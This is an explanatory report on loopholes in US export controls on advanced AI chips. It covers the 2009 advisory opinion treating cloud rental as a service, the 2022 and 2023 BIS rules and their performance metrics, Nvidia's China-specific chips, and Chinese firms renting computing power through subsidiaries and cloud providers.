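# Loopholes in US semiconductor export controls, from the first AI chip rule to the 2026 rule on remote access

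## How US export controls work and why renting a computer was not an export

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get the government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, BIS has required a license to ship the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. For the next four years, however, the rules generally did not stop a Chinese company from using the same chips over the internet by renting time on machines in another country.

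In a letter of January 2009, long before the chip rules, BIS advised that a company renting out computing power provides a service and does not export anything by doing so. The reasoning is easier to follow if you know what the chips do and how the law defines an export.

### AI chips and the business of renting them

Large AI models need a great deal of computing, both to train and to use. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers (the model weights) until it performs well, which for a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Every answer the trained model gives then takes more computing. Most of this work is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, and AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of these operations at once.

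Few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips but does not make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures its A100, which Nvidia (2020) described at its launch. Anyone can copy a research paper or a dataset, but a country that can neither buy nor make these chips has no quick substitute. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) called advanced semiconductors China's largest strategic dependency on the United States and its allies. China spent $385 billion on imported semiconductors of all kinds in 2024, more than it spent on oil. McGuire estimated that the best American AI chips were five times better than the best Chinese one. American companies also had far more AI chips made.

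The US government justifies its controls by what the computing power can be used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance. It adds that China wants such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. These reasons apply whether a developer owns the chips or rents them, because a model trained on a rented machine is just as useful for designing a missile.

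Renting is also the normal way to get computing power. A cloud provider fills a data center with servers and sells access to them over a network, by the hour or under longer contracts. The industry calls selling bare computing power infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and selling access to a finished program on the provider's machines software as a service. An IaaS customer can connect from anywhere, upload a program and data, run the program on the provider's chips and download the result. Nvidia designed the A100 with this business in mind, so a provider can split one chip into as many as seven isolated parts and rent each to a different customer. A developer can also rent thousands of whole chips at once to train a model, then download the same file of model weights that its own data center would have produced.

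### What the law controls

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which deals mainly with the movement of items. The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* limits "item" to "a commodity, software, or technology," which leaves out services. The act covers three kinds of movement. Shipping a chip from California to Singapore is an export, and sending it on from Singapore to Malaysia is a reexport. If the chip stays in Malaysia but passes to a new user, or the same user puts it to a new use, that is an in-country transfer.

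BIS sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply well beyond the US border. As the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the regulations cover everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, foreign goods with enough American content, and certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or software. The direct product provision matters a great deal for AI chips because TSMC makes the A100 in Taiwan, and a chip can go from there to a buyer in China without entering the United States. BIS can still require a license for that shipment because the chip was made with American technology.

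An exporter first classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, in which BIS gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. The ECCN and the destination determine whether the shipment needs a license, unless a license exception applies. BIS reviews license applications under a published policy that may favor approval, favor denial or leave the outcome open. In 2023, BIS set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

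These controls depend on what the item is and where it goes, but BIS can also restrict exports by user. Its Entity List names foreign organizations to which exports need a license, which BIS usually refuses. To list an organization, the government must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organization is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). License requirements differ from one organization to the next, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2025), so an exporter has to read the individual entry.

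A control may instead depend on how the buyer will use the item. These end-use controls can cover goods that otherwise need no license, but they apply only if the seller knows about the restricted use, such as installing the item in a supercomputer in China. The regulations define "knowledge" broadly to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty.

Each of these BIS controls applies only when an item moves. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2023 that controls on items, users and uses apply only to physical goods, software and technology, so they do not cover services such as cloud computing. Putting a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List stops a supplier from shipping it a server, but does not by itself stop a provider from renting time on a server to the laboratory if the server stays where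 it is.

ECRA contains one power that reaches services, because it applies to people rather than goods. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President*, the government controls certain activities of "United States persons" anywhere in the world. These include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the country. The power does not cover ordinary commercial work on AI, because it extends only to activities connected with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, certain plants and maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

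### A sale inside the United States

A supplier who sells a controlled chip to a buyer in Virginia, for use in Virginia, has not exported it, whoever the buyer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and an in-country transfer, by definition, happens inside a foreign country. A domestic sale is therefore not one of the three regulated movements.

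The regulations do treat one kind of event in the United States as an export. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer who works there, it makes a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. This rule covers only knowledge and human-readable code, so it excludes chips and object code, the form of a program that a machine runs.

According to CSET, the chip controls as they stood in 2023 allowed a Chinese cloud company with a data center in the United States to buy restricted chips for it, since the chips would not leave the country. The company could then offer customers in China access to them. CSET named an Alibaba Cloud site in Virginia and a Tencent Cloud site in San Francisco as possible examples. A license would be needed only if someone later tried to ship the chips abroad.

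### Measuring a chip

To control chips by their power, BIS needs a yardstick that works across different designs. The main one is total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes to 3A090, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), define it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so a buyer can usually multiply the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet by the bit length without doubling it. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together.

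Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. A chip can handle short numbers faster than long ones, so TPP corrects for this by multiplying speed by bit length. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 gives a TPP of 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. On 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for precise simulations, it performs 19.5 trillion, and 19.5 × 64 is 1,248. The highest result counts, so the A100 has a TPP of 4,992, slightly above the 4,800 that BIS has used as a threshold for AI chips.

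Under a further rule, BIS uses a chip's speed on "dense" calculations, in which the chip has to process every number. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion operations a second at 16 bits for the A100, twice the figure above, but that speed is for calculations in which the chip can skip over zeros in a regular pattern. Using it would give the A100 a score of 9,984.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. Only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area. The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. A limit on TPP alone would exempt a small chip even if it had as much computing power per square millimeter as a large one, and a buyer could order more of the small chips to compensate.

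TPP also adds up across machines. A thousand A100s have a combined TPP of just under five million, whether they belong to one owner or a hundred customers share them. Because TPP describes the hardware, it doesn't depend on where the user is.

### The advisory opinion of January 2009

US export controls set performance limits on computers before cloud computing arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a measure called adjusted peak performance and named a license exception, APP, after it. The exception let exporters ship certain powerful computers without applying for a license each time. One of its conditions barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, either physically or "computationally." So the regulations already restricted remote access in this one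 case, as a condition on shipping the hardware.

In October 2008 BIS received a request for advice on how these rules applied to computing over the internet. The request came from a cloud provider, according to *Exporting into the Cloud*, by the law firm Kelley Drye. Companies had begun to offer services that were modest by later standards, providing capacity to store data or run set programs on data customers supplied. Customers needed some software to connect, most of it open source, and the provider could not see which application a customer was running.

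The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied on January 13 that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The machine stays in the data center and the customer gets back processed data. BIS added that if the provider also sends the customer software, manuals or technical help that is not publicly available, the usual rules apply to what it sends.

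The inquirer also asked who is responsible if a foreign customer uses the rented machines to produce controlled technical data and downloads it. BIS concluded that the provider is normally not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit of the transaction. But under the EAR an exporter has to be a person in the United States, so BIS noted that a customer abroad cannot be the exporter either. In such cases the letter's reasoning seems to leave the export without an exporter, although lawyers have often summarized the letter as making the customer responsible.

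Two of the answers limited this freedom on paper. Separate rules on US persons barred providers from helping with missile projects in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS confirmed that renting out computers could break those rules, but only if the provider knew that its service would directly assist the project. BIS also held that a provider need not ask about a customer's nationality, and the inquirer had said that providers could not see what their customers ran. The rules were therefore unlikely to stop a customer who did not reveal its purpose. The letter ended by noting that a service to certain countries or people may need a license under separate Treasury Department sanctions.

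The letter's least noticed answer concerned the access condition in the APP exception. BIS accepted that the condition still applied to a machine shipped under the exception, even when its owner used it to provide a service. But it set the condition aside for clouds in which many systems share the work and nobody can tell which one a given user is on. This reason was practical and depended on how clouds worked in 2008. It would be much weaker for a developer who reserves a block of AI chips for a two-month training run, because the provider can identify the machines that the developer is using.

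### Later confirmations and the view at the time

BIS addressed the subject twice more in the next six years, building on its first letter both times. In January 2011 it considered a provider's own foreign technicians, who might see controlled data that customers had stored. It reasoned that the provider does not make a deemed export when such a technician monitors the system, because the provider is not an exporter. The lawyer Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that anyone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they export anything in the ordinary sense, which is why the export is called "deemed."

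The third letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covered customers who use a program on the provider's server without downloading it. The inquirer asked specifically about certain encryption software, which in some cases needed a license for export to foreign governments. BIS answered that no software leaves the country, because the foreign user sends data to the server, which processes it and sends back the result. So even a foreign government needed no license to use the software on a server in the United States, although BIS acknowledged that some technology might be exported in the process.

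The reasoning follows the literal words of the law. The older Export Administration Act, in the U.S. Code (2014), also defined an export as goods or technology leaving the country. But the reasoning fits the purpose of the controls less well. *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, Export Law Blog's commentary on the third letter, pointed out that someone abroad who runs a program on an American server uses it exactly as if it were on the hard drive at home. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a foreign visitor who merely looked at American equipment could count as receiving controlled technology, yet BIS considered a foreign customer who ran the same equipment from overseas for a year to have received only a service.

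Few people had reason to worry at the time that renting a computer was not an export. The companies that BIS answered in the three letters were worried about their customers' files, their foreign staff and their software licenses. None asked about access to scarce hardware, and BIS signed the first letter eleven years before the A100 came out. Lawyers who advised exporters mostly welcomed the clarity. DeButts (2014) wrote that the third opinion completed the guidance on how providers could legally serve customers abroad, and Latham & Watkins credit it with letting the software-as-a-service industry grow quickly. Renting is also a way around a control only where the control on buying is strict, and restrictions on computers were loosening in those years. The 2006 rule that introduced the new performance formula also removed the section of the EAR devoted to high-performance computers.

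The three advisory opinions were not regulations. Each answered one inquirer on one set of facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. But when Congress passed ECRA in 2018, it still defined exports in terms of shipment or transmission and did not add services to the definition of an item. The 2009 letter therefore remained BIS's position through its first controls on AI chips in October 2022 and until it issued a new rule in November 2026. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), that rule narrows the old exemption without fully overturning it.

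## October 2022: the first rule on AI chips and its gaps

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022, and the chip controls took effect two weeks later. BIS wanted to limit China's access to advanced computing for its military, intelligence services and surveillance of citizens. It wrote that China already used advanced computing systems to plan operations and logistics, to run autonomous equipment for radar and jamming, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

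Anyone who wanted to send a covered chip to China, or to transfer one inside China, now needed a license, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse. This applied whether the buyer was a civilian company or an army laboratory. The rule also covered foreign-made chips such as the A100, if the supplier knew they were going to China. BIS expected these requirements to add about 1,600 license applications a year. In January 2023, it extended the controls to Macau.

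### What the rule controlled

The new entry for AI chips, 3A090, covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip's computing power, on essentially the measure that BIS later named TPP, had to be 4,800 or more. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting all its connections in both directions except those to volatile memory.

The second figure, the speed of the links between chips, matters because a large AI model does not fit on one chip. Developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange intermediate results throughout training. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle part of the time. The A100 exceeded the first limit by 4 percent and met the second exactly, so BIS very probably set the limits with that chip in mind.

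The chip test applied to each chip separately, so a buyer could still have built a very large machine out of weaker chips. BIS therefore added an end-use control on supercomputers, which it defined as systems that can perform 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (roughly a 65-by-64-foot room with a 10-foot ceiling). About 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. A supplier who knew that a chip would go into such a machine needed a license even if the chip was too weak to be covered by 3A090. But the control applied only to a supercomputer "located in or destined to" China, so it didn't cover a Chinese company's machine in Malaysia.

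BIS also used its power over US persons, which can reach services as well as goods. Americans now needed a license to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when the equipment involved was not subject to the EAR. The restriction covered factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or the more advanced kinds of memory. Repairing a machine there counted as help. BIS argued that advanced chips could end up in weapons programs and that an American engineer often could not tell whether they would. The same argument could apply to computing power rented to an unknown customer in China, but BIS used it only for chip production.

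### The A800 and H800

3A090 did not cover a chip that missed either of its conditions, and Nvidia used this gap within weeks. Its A800 was an A100 with the transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia told Reuters, in a statement carried by The Express Tribune, that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022, met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it." The last point mattered legally because 3A090 also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach the higher rate.

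In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a version for China of its newer and faster H100. Nvidia reduced the data transfer speed between chips from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, a larger cut than before. The rule set no limit on computing power for chips below 600 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that used the H800, reported that Nvidia had also reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers. The chip test did not require this, but the supercomputer definition counts 64-bit speed, so the reduction may have let a buyer install more H800s before the machine qualified as a supercomputer. AI training loses little from the reduction because it mostly uses shorter numbers.

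Early estimates of the slower links' effect varied. A Reuters report of May 2023, printed in the Taipei Times (2023), estimated that the H800 was 10 to 30 percent slower than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks and suggested that some costs could double. Naveen Rao, whose company MosaicML helped customers train models on limited hardware, gave the same range and expected programmers to find ways around the limit. An unnamed industry source said a $10 million training run might cost a Chinese company $20 million, which Alibaba or Baidu could easily pay. These were informed guesses, made before Nvidia was shipping the H800 in large numbers.

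Tencent estimated that the H800 would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days, on the systems it already had, to four. The estimate shows that a Chinese company could get much faster machines after the controls than it had before them, though it does not measure the effect of the H800's slower links.

There is still a case for the rule's design. The Reuters report describes a strategy of avoiding a shock so great that Chinese companies would abandon American chips and work harder on their own. A chip industry executive told Reuters that regulators wanted a limit that would do little damage at first and more over time. Because the rule fixed the maximum transfer rate, each new generation of chips would have had to give up more of its speed to be sold in China. The H800 already gave up more than the A800. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, predicted that the gap would "grow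 quickly over time."

DeepSeek provides better evidence than the forecasts, because its engineers published an account of how they trained a leading model on H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 chips in servers of eight. A later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), explains how the engineers designed the model and its training around the slow links.

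They avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits the work of each layer of a model between several chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. To do without it, they had to reduce the memory used in training. They also scheduled the work so that the chips could compute on one batch of data while sending another.

The third change was to the model itself. DeepSeek-V3 contains many small sub-networks called experts, and each piece of text goes to only a few of them. In the arrangement the engineers describe, 256 experts sit on eight servers and each piece of text needs eight experts, so in the worst case it would have to travel to all eight servers over the network, which is slower still than the H800's own links. DeepSeek restricted the choice of experts so that no piece of text goes to more than four servers, which halves the worst-case traffic between servers. The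 data travels once to each server, and the chips inside pass it on over their faster links.

During training, these methods used up to 20 of the processing units inside each H800 for communication, which left fewer for calculations. Zhao and colleagues do not compare their run with one on H100s, so their paper does not show the full effect of the slower links. Their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but they installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints." That limit may have mattered more, because a shortage of chips is harder to program around than a slow connection.

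BIS closed this gap in its October 2023 update, which took effect immediately for the A800 and H800. Nvidia's shares dipped after a report that the update could cost it $5 billion in Chinese orders, according to Fortune (2023). By then many of the chips were already in China, and the update did not require anyone to give them back. BNN Bloomberg's *Tencent Stockpiled Nvidia AI Chips for a Couple of Generations* cites an analyst's note that the video company Kuaishou had stockpiled 10,000 A800s, about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, though of an older type. ABC17 News' *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, describing the company's supply of H800s as "a pretty good inventory".

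### Subsidiaries

The October 2022 rule required a license for chips going "to or within" China, so a Chinese company could avoid it by taking delivery somewhere else. For example, a company in Shanghai could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and have it order a thousand A100s for a data center there. The chip control would not apply to that order. The provision on foreign-made chips also depends on the chips going to China, and the supercomputer control covers only machines in China or on their way there. The seller would therefore need no license unless the subsidiary was on the Entity List or the seller knew that it meant to send the chips on to Shanghai.

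Other parts of the October 2022 rule did take into account where a company was headquartered. BIS treated factories in China more leniently if their owners were headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. It also gave a temporary license for supply-chain work in China only to companies headquartered outside China and other restricted countries. BIS did not apply a headquarters test to chip buyers until the headquarters rule of November 2023.

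The Entity List had a separate, older problem with subsidiaries. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime, a facial recognition company, in 2019 over its alleged role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In 2020 BIS changed the entry to name only Beijing SenseTime, one of the group's companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported that SenseTime's lawyers had concluded the rest of the group could keep buying from American suppliers, and that SenseTime had told investors the listing had not materially harmed its business. The October 2022 rule widened the range of foreign-made goods that 28 listed organizations, including Beijing SenseTime, could not receive without a license, but SenseTime's entry still named only that company.

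In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend the restrictions to any company in which listed organizations own 50 percent or more, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Sept. 30)* (2025). The rule would not by itself cover a listed company's parent or sister companies, such as the rest of the SenseTime group in the case of Beijing SenseTime.

### Rented chips

The rule did not change BIS's 2009 description of cloud access as a service outside the EAR. A provider in Singapore could buy A100s without a license, install them there and rent them to a laboratory in Beijing. The rule did not restrict this rental because the chips never moved to China, the supercomputer control did not apply to a machine in Singapore, and the limits on US persons concerned chip factories. The rule also did not stop a provider inside China from renting out A100s it had imported before the controls. Lau acknowledged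 in late 2023 that Tencent had been renting out its Nvidia chips in this way, and he expected the tighter rules to limit that business.

The first prominent evidence that restricted companies were renting chips came in March 2023, when the Financial Times reported on iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice recognition company that had been on the Entity List since 2019. Two iFlytek employees told the newspaper that the company rented A100s. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* quotes part of the report. According to ForkLog's *Media*, the employees said that renting was expensive, but over a long period it was effectively as good as owning the chips.

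AI-Galaxy, a cloud company in Shanghai founded by former employees of Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud business, charged $10 an hour for eight A100s. At that rate, a customer could use a thousand chips for 30 days for about $900,000. According to *Restricted Chips Slip Through*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the report, AI-Galaxy had bought its chips before the ban. An executive at another cloud company, in Shenzhen, told the newspaper that many customers approached it through shell companies. An employee of an unnamed American company said it offered A100s to Chinese customers over the cloud because its lawyers believed the export controls did not cover this.

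None of this establishes where iFlytek's rented machines were, and how the rule applied depends on their location. If they were in China and the chips had arrived before October 2022, the rule did not yet apply when the chips were shipped, and the case shows only that China had a stock of A100s. If the chips arrived in China later, someone had probably smuggled them in. The gap that later drew the most attention was that a Chinese company could use chips abroad that nobody could legally ship to it. iFlytek was using that gap only if the machines were outside China.

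The limited evidence suggests that this renting took place within China. AI-Galaxy and the Shenzhen provider were both Chinese, and Trivium China's *Hidden in the cloud* (2023) describes the providers in the report as state-backed. CSET noted that the reporting gave no evidence that the provider was based outside China. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* summarizes a later Financial Times report, which found that Chinese data centers were renting out eight A100s for $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States. At those prices, companies in China had little reason to rent A100s abroad. Clearer evidence of cross-border renting came from Osawa and Holmes's *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, which reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centers outside China.

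Three senior SenseTime employees told the Financial Times that the company had used intermediaries to buy banned components, and ForkLog reported that it bought through subsidiaries that were not on the Entity List. Without the dates of the purchases, it is impossible to know whether they were illegal. Such a subsidiary could lawfully buy an A100 before October 2022, but afterwards any buyer in China needed a license. SenseTime said it complied with international trade standards.

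iFlytek has gone on renting, though no longer only American chips. In 2025 it set aside 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) to lease Chinese-made computing power, according to Caixin's *iFlytek to Funnel $330 Million From Fundraiser Into Leasing Domestic AI Muscle* (2025).

### What existing law could reach

Two months after the Financial Times report, CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington research group, published the first part of a study of what BIS could do about cloud access under existing law. They considered two possible goals. BIS could try to stop anyone in China from using the chips covered by 3A090, or to deny cloud services of any kind to China's military, security and intelligence services.

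For either goal, BIS would have to rely on its power over US persons, since its other controls apply only to items. In the first part, CSET wrote that BIS arguably had the authority to bar US persons from renting advanced chips to anyone in China. This was only arguable because the statute ties the power to weapons programs and to foreign military, security and intelligence services. To justify a ban covering all customers in China, BIS would have had to reason, as it did for chip factories, that it could not reliably separate civilian customers from military ones.

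Such a ban would have covered some cloud providers but not others. CSET gave the example of OVHcloud, a French company with a data center in Indonesia. OVHcloud is not a US person, so BIS could act only if an American worked on the sale. The same is true of a Baidu data center in Beijing. A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company is not a US person either, although its American employees are.

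CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) advised against trying to block all cloud users in China because a general ban "does not appear feasible and may have adverse consequences." No other country has an equivalent of the US persons controls, so foreign providers could keep selling to China by taking Americans off their sales teams. American providers could not do this and would lose business to them. Providers also had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips they used. BIS could punish a provider only if it later discovered that the provider had known it was serving a customer in China. Chinese companies might also get as much total computing power by buying or renting more chips below the limits, which in 2023 still included the A800 and H800.

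The narrower goal had firmer legal support. Since January 2021, US persons had needed a license to assist the intelligence arms of certain foreign militaries, including China's. In December 2022 Congress gave BIS authority over support for foreign "military, security, or intelligence services" generally. Such support could include renting them computers, but BIS had not yet used the authority when CSET wrote. A ban on this basis could cover any cloud service to the People's Liberation Army, whatever chips it ran on, so renting weaker chips would not get around it.

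CSET acknowledged that the other objections also apply to the narrower goal. Foreign providers could still avoid the control, and American ones still did not have to know who their customers were. Allied governments might also disagree about which Chinese companies were helping the security services. CSET also thought it nearly impossible to be sure that any Chinese organization is purely commercial, because China deliberately links its civilian and military industries. BIS had controlled chip sales to all of China for much the same reason, which is also the best argument for the broad ban that CSET rejected. The case for the narrow control rests on what BIS could enforce and the cost to American companies.

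In *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, Reinsch and Putnam of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) also preferred to restrict particular users. They considered waiting before acting, because advanced chips had probably been in China before the controls. They rejected licensing by use as the hardest option to run, since it would depend on customers telling the truth about their plans. A list of barred customers could use the existing system, but they expected companies to change their names to stay off it. Three years later, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still considered it an open question whether cloud controls could work. It thought the answer would depend on their scope, how well the government could enforce them, and how it defined a cloud service as an export.

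## October 2023 and April 2024: two updates that left the cloud open

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first major update to the chip controls on October 17, 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. BIS wrote that it had learned some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. It had also seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. The update set new limits for the chips and a new license requirement for the subsidiaries, and BIS asked the public for advice on cloud services.

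### New limits for chips

The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it was both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800. BIS dropped the transfer rate test in the October 2023 update, according to *semiconductor and advanced computing export control rules* (2023), a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. BIS told one commenter the opposite, but the new text of 3A090 contains no transfer rate. Only 3A991, a lightly controlled entry for weaker chips, still has one.

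BIS replaced the old test with combinations of TPP and performance density. For chips designed or marketed for data centers, the limits were:

| TPP | Performance density | Entry | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a | license, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | license, normally refused |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b | advance notice to BIS |
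| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b | advance notice to BIS |

The TPP limit of 4,800 now applied regardless of link speed, so manufacturers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing a chip's links. The A800 was covered because it had kept the A100's full TPP of 4,992.

The density limit of 5.92, again just below the A100's own figure of about 6.04, addressed the workaround of buying many small chips instead. If Nvidia had cut the A100 design into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the same density as the whole, so each would still have needed a license. Four equal chips would each have had a TPP of 1,248 and escaped the limit, but the buyer would have had to connect four times as many chips and move more data between them.

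3A090.b covered chips trimmed to fall just short of the main limits. BIS thought a developer with enough money could still train large AI systems on them. It created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which allows some sales without a license. The exporter tells BIS about an order before the first shipment, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to object. The exception excludes military buyers. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year.

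A designer could also try to escape the limits by spreading the same computing power over more silicon to lower the density, but the limits make this expensive. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need more than 2,900 square millimeters of silicon, over three times the area of an A100, to bring its density below 1.6.

BIS was more lenient with chips sold for gaming and other uses outside data centers. Those with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt from 3A090, and those above it qualified for the notice procedure. The distinction depends partly on how a manufacturer markets a chip, and buyers can ignore the marketing. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites reporting that people in China use Nvidia's gaming cards for AI. Nvidia's software stops one such card, the RTX 4090, from exchanging data directly with others, but in 2024 a startup called Tiny Corp. published modified software that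 removed the restriction.

### The headquarters rule

The headquarters rule closed the gap for foreign subsidiaries on November 17, 2023. From then on, a seller needed a license if it knew the chips were going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another D:5 country, even if the delivery address was elsewhere. BIS would normally refuse the license.

BIS explained that Chinese companies could otherwise set up "cloud or data servers in other countries" and go on training their models there. But the rule depended on who received the chips, not on who used them afterwards. A Chinese-owned provider could no longer get H100s for a data center in Singapore, but a Singaporean-owned provider could buy them there without a license and rent them all to the same Chinese company. The rule also did not cover chips that a Chinese company bought in Virginia to use there,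 because a domestic sale is not an export.

BIS also extended the ordinary license requirement beyond China and Macau to other countries where it feared buyers might pass chips on, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It would normally approve sales there unless the buyer had a Chinese parent. Singapore and Malaysia were not among these countries.

The headquarters rule depends on how well the seller knows its customer. A company's address is easy to check, but its ultimate parent may be hard to identify through several layers of ownership. BIS asked the public how it should define a headquarters and whether sellers could get the information they needed. There was later doubt about whether the rule still applied. According to Mondaq (2026), BIS confirmed in guidance of May 2026 that the rule remained fully in force and that exporters had to look beyond the immediate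 customer to its parent.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit the new limits. Its published speed is 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which give the same TPP:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The die measures about 814 square millimeters, so the performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.91.

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below 2,400. If it had reached 2,400, the chip's density would have put it in 3A090.b, and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. Because the TPP is above 1,600, the density also has to be under 3.2, and it is about 9 percent below that limit. The density limit explains why the H20 is such a large chip for its speed. At a TPP of 2,368, any die smaller than 740 square millimeters would have been too dense. Nvidia used the same silicon as in the H100 and disabled much of its computing capacity.

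The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so by BIS's measure the H20 has only 15 percent of its computing power. (Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which is far too high for raw computing power.) But the H20's links run at 900 gigabytes a second, as fast as the H100's. Nvidia had slowed the links of the A800 and H800 to pass a test that BIS had since dropped.

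The H20 also has more memory than the standard H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35). Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory, yet memory often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. A language model generates its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each one.

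An H20 takes about 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 70 billion weights that fill 70 gigabytes, and only half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. An H100 does the arithmetic nearly seven times faster but takes 21 milliseconds to read the weights, so the H20 is faster for a single user. Providers usually answer several users at once with each reading of the weights, which makes computing power matter more. On these idealized figures, the H100 becomes faster at around 45 simultaneous users. The H20 also has 26 gigabytes of memory left to hold the users' conversations, while the H100 has 10.

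Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license until April 2025, when the government told the company by letter that it needed one for the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The government had in effect brought back a transfer-rate test and added one for memory, without changing 3A090. In July 2025, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licenses, and in August the company agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and by the autumn Nvidia was selling very few. Since December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China, the argument has mostly been about that chip.

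### Whether limits only invite redesign

The A800, H800 and H20 seem to follow a pattern in which BIS sets a limit, Nvidia designs a chip just below it, and BIS has to start again. Gupta and colleagues, of the University of California, Berkeley, call this a "whack-a-mole approach" and consider it deeply flawed. They argue that performance limits cannot stay effective because better software keeps making weaker chips more useful.

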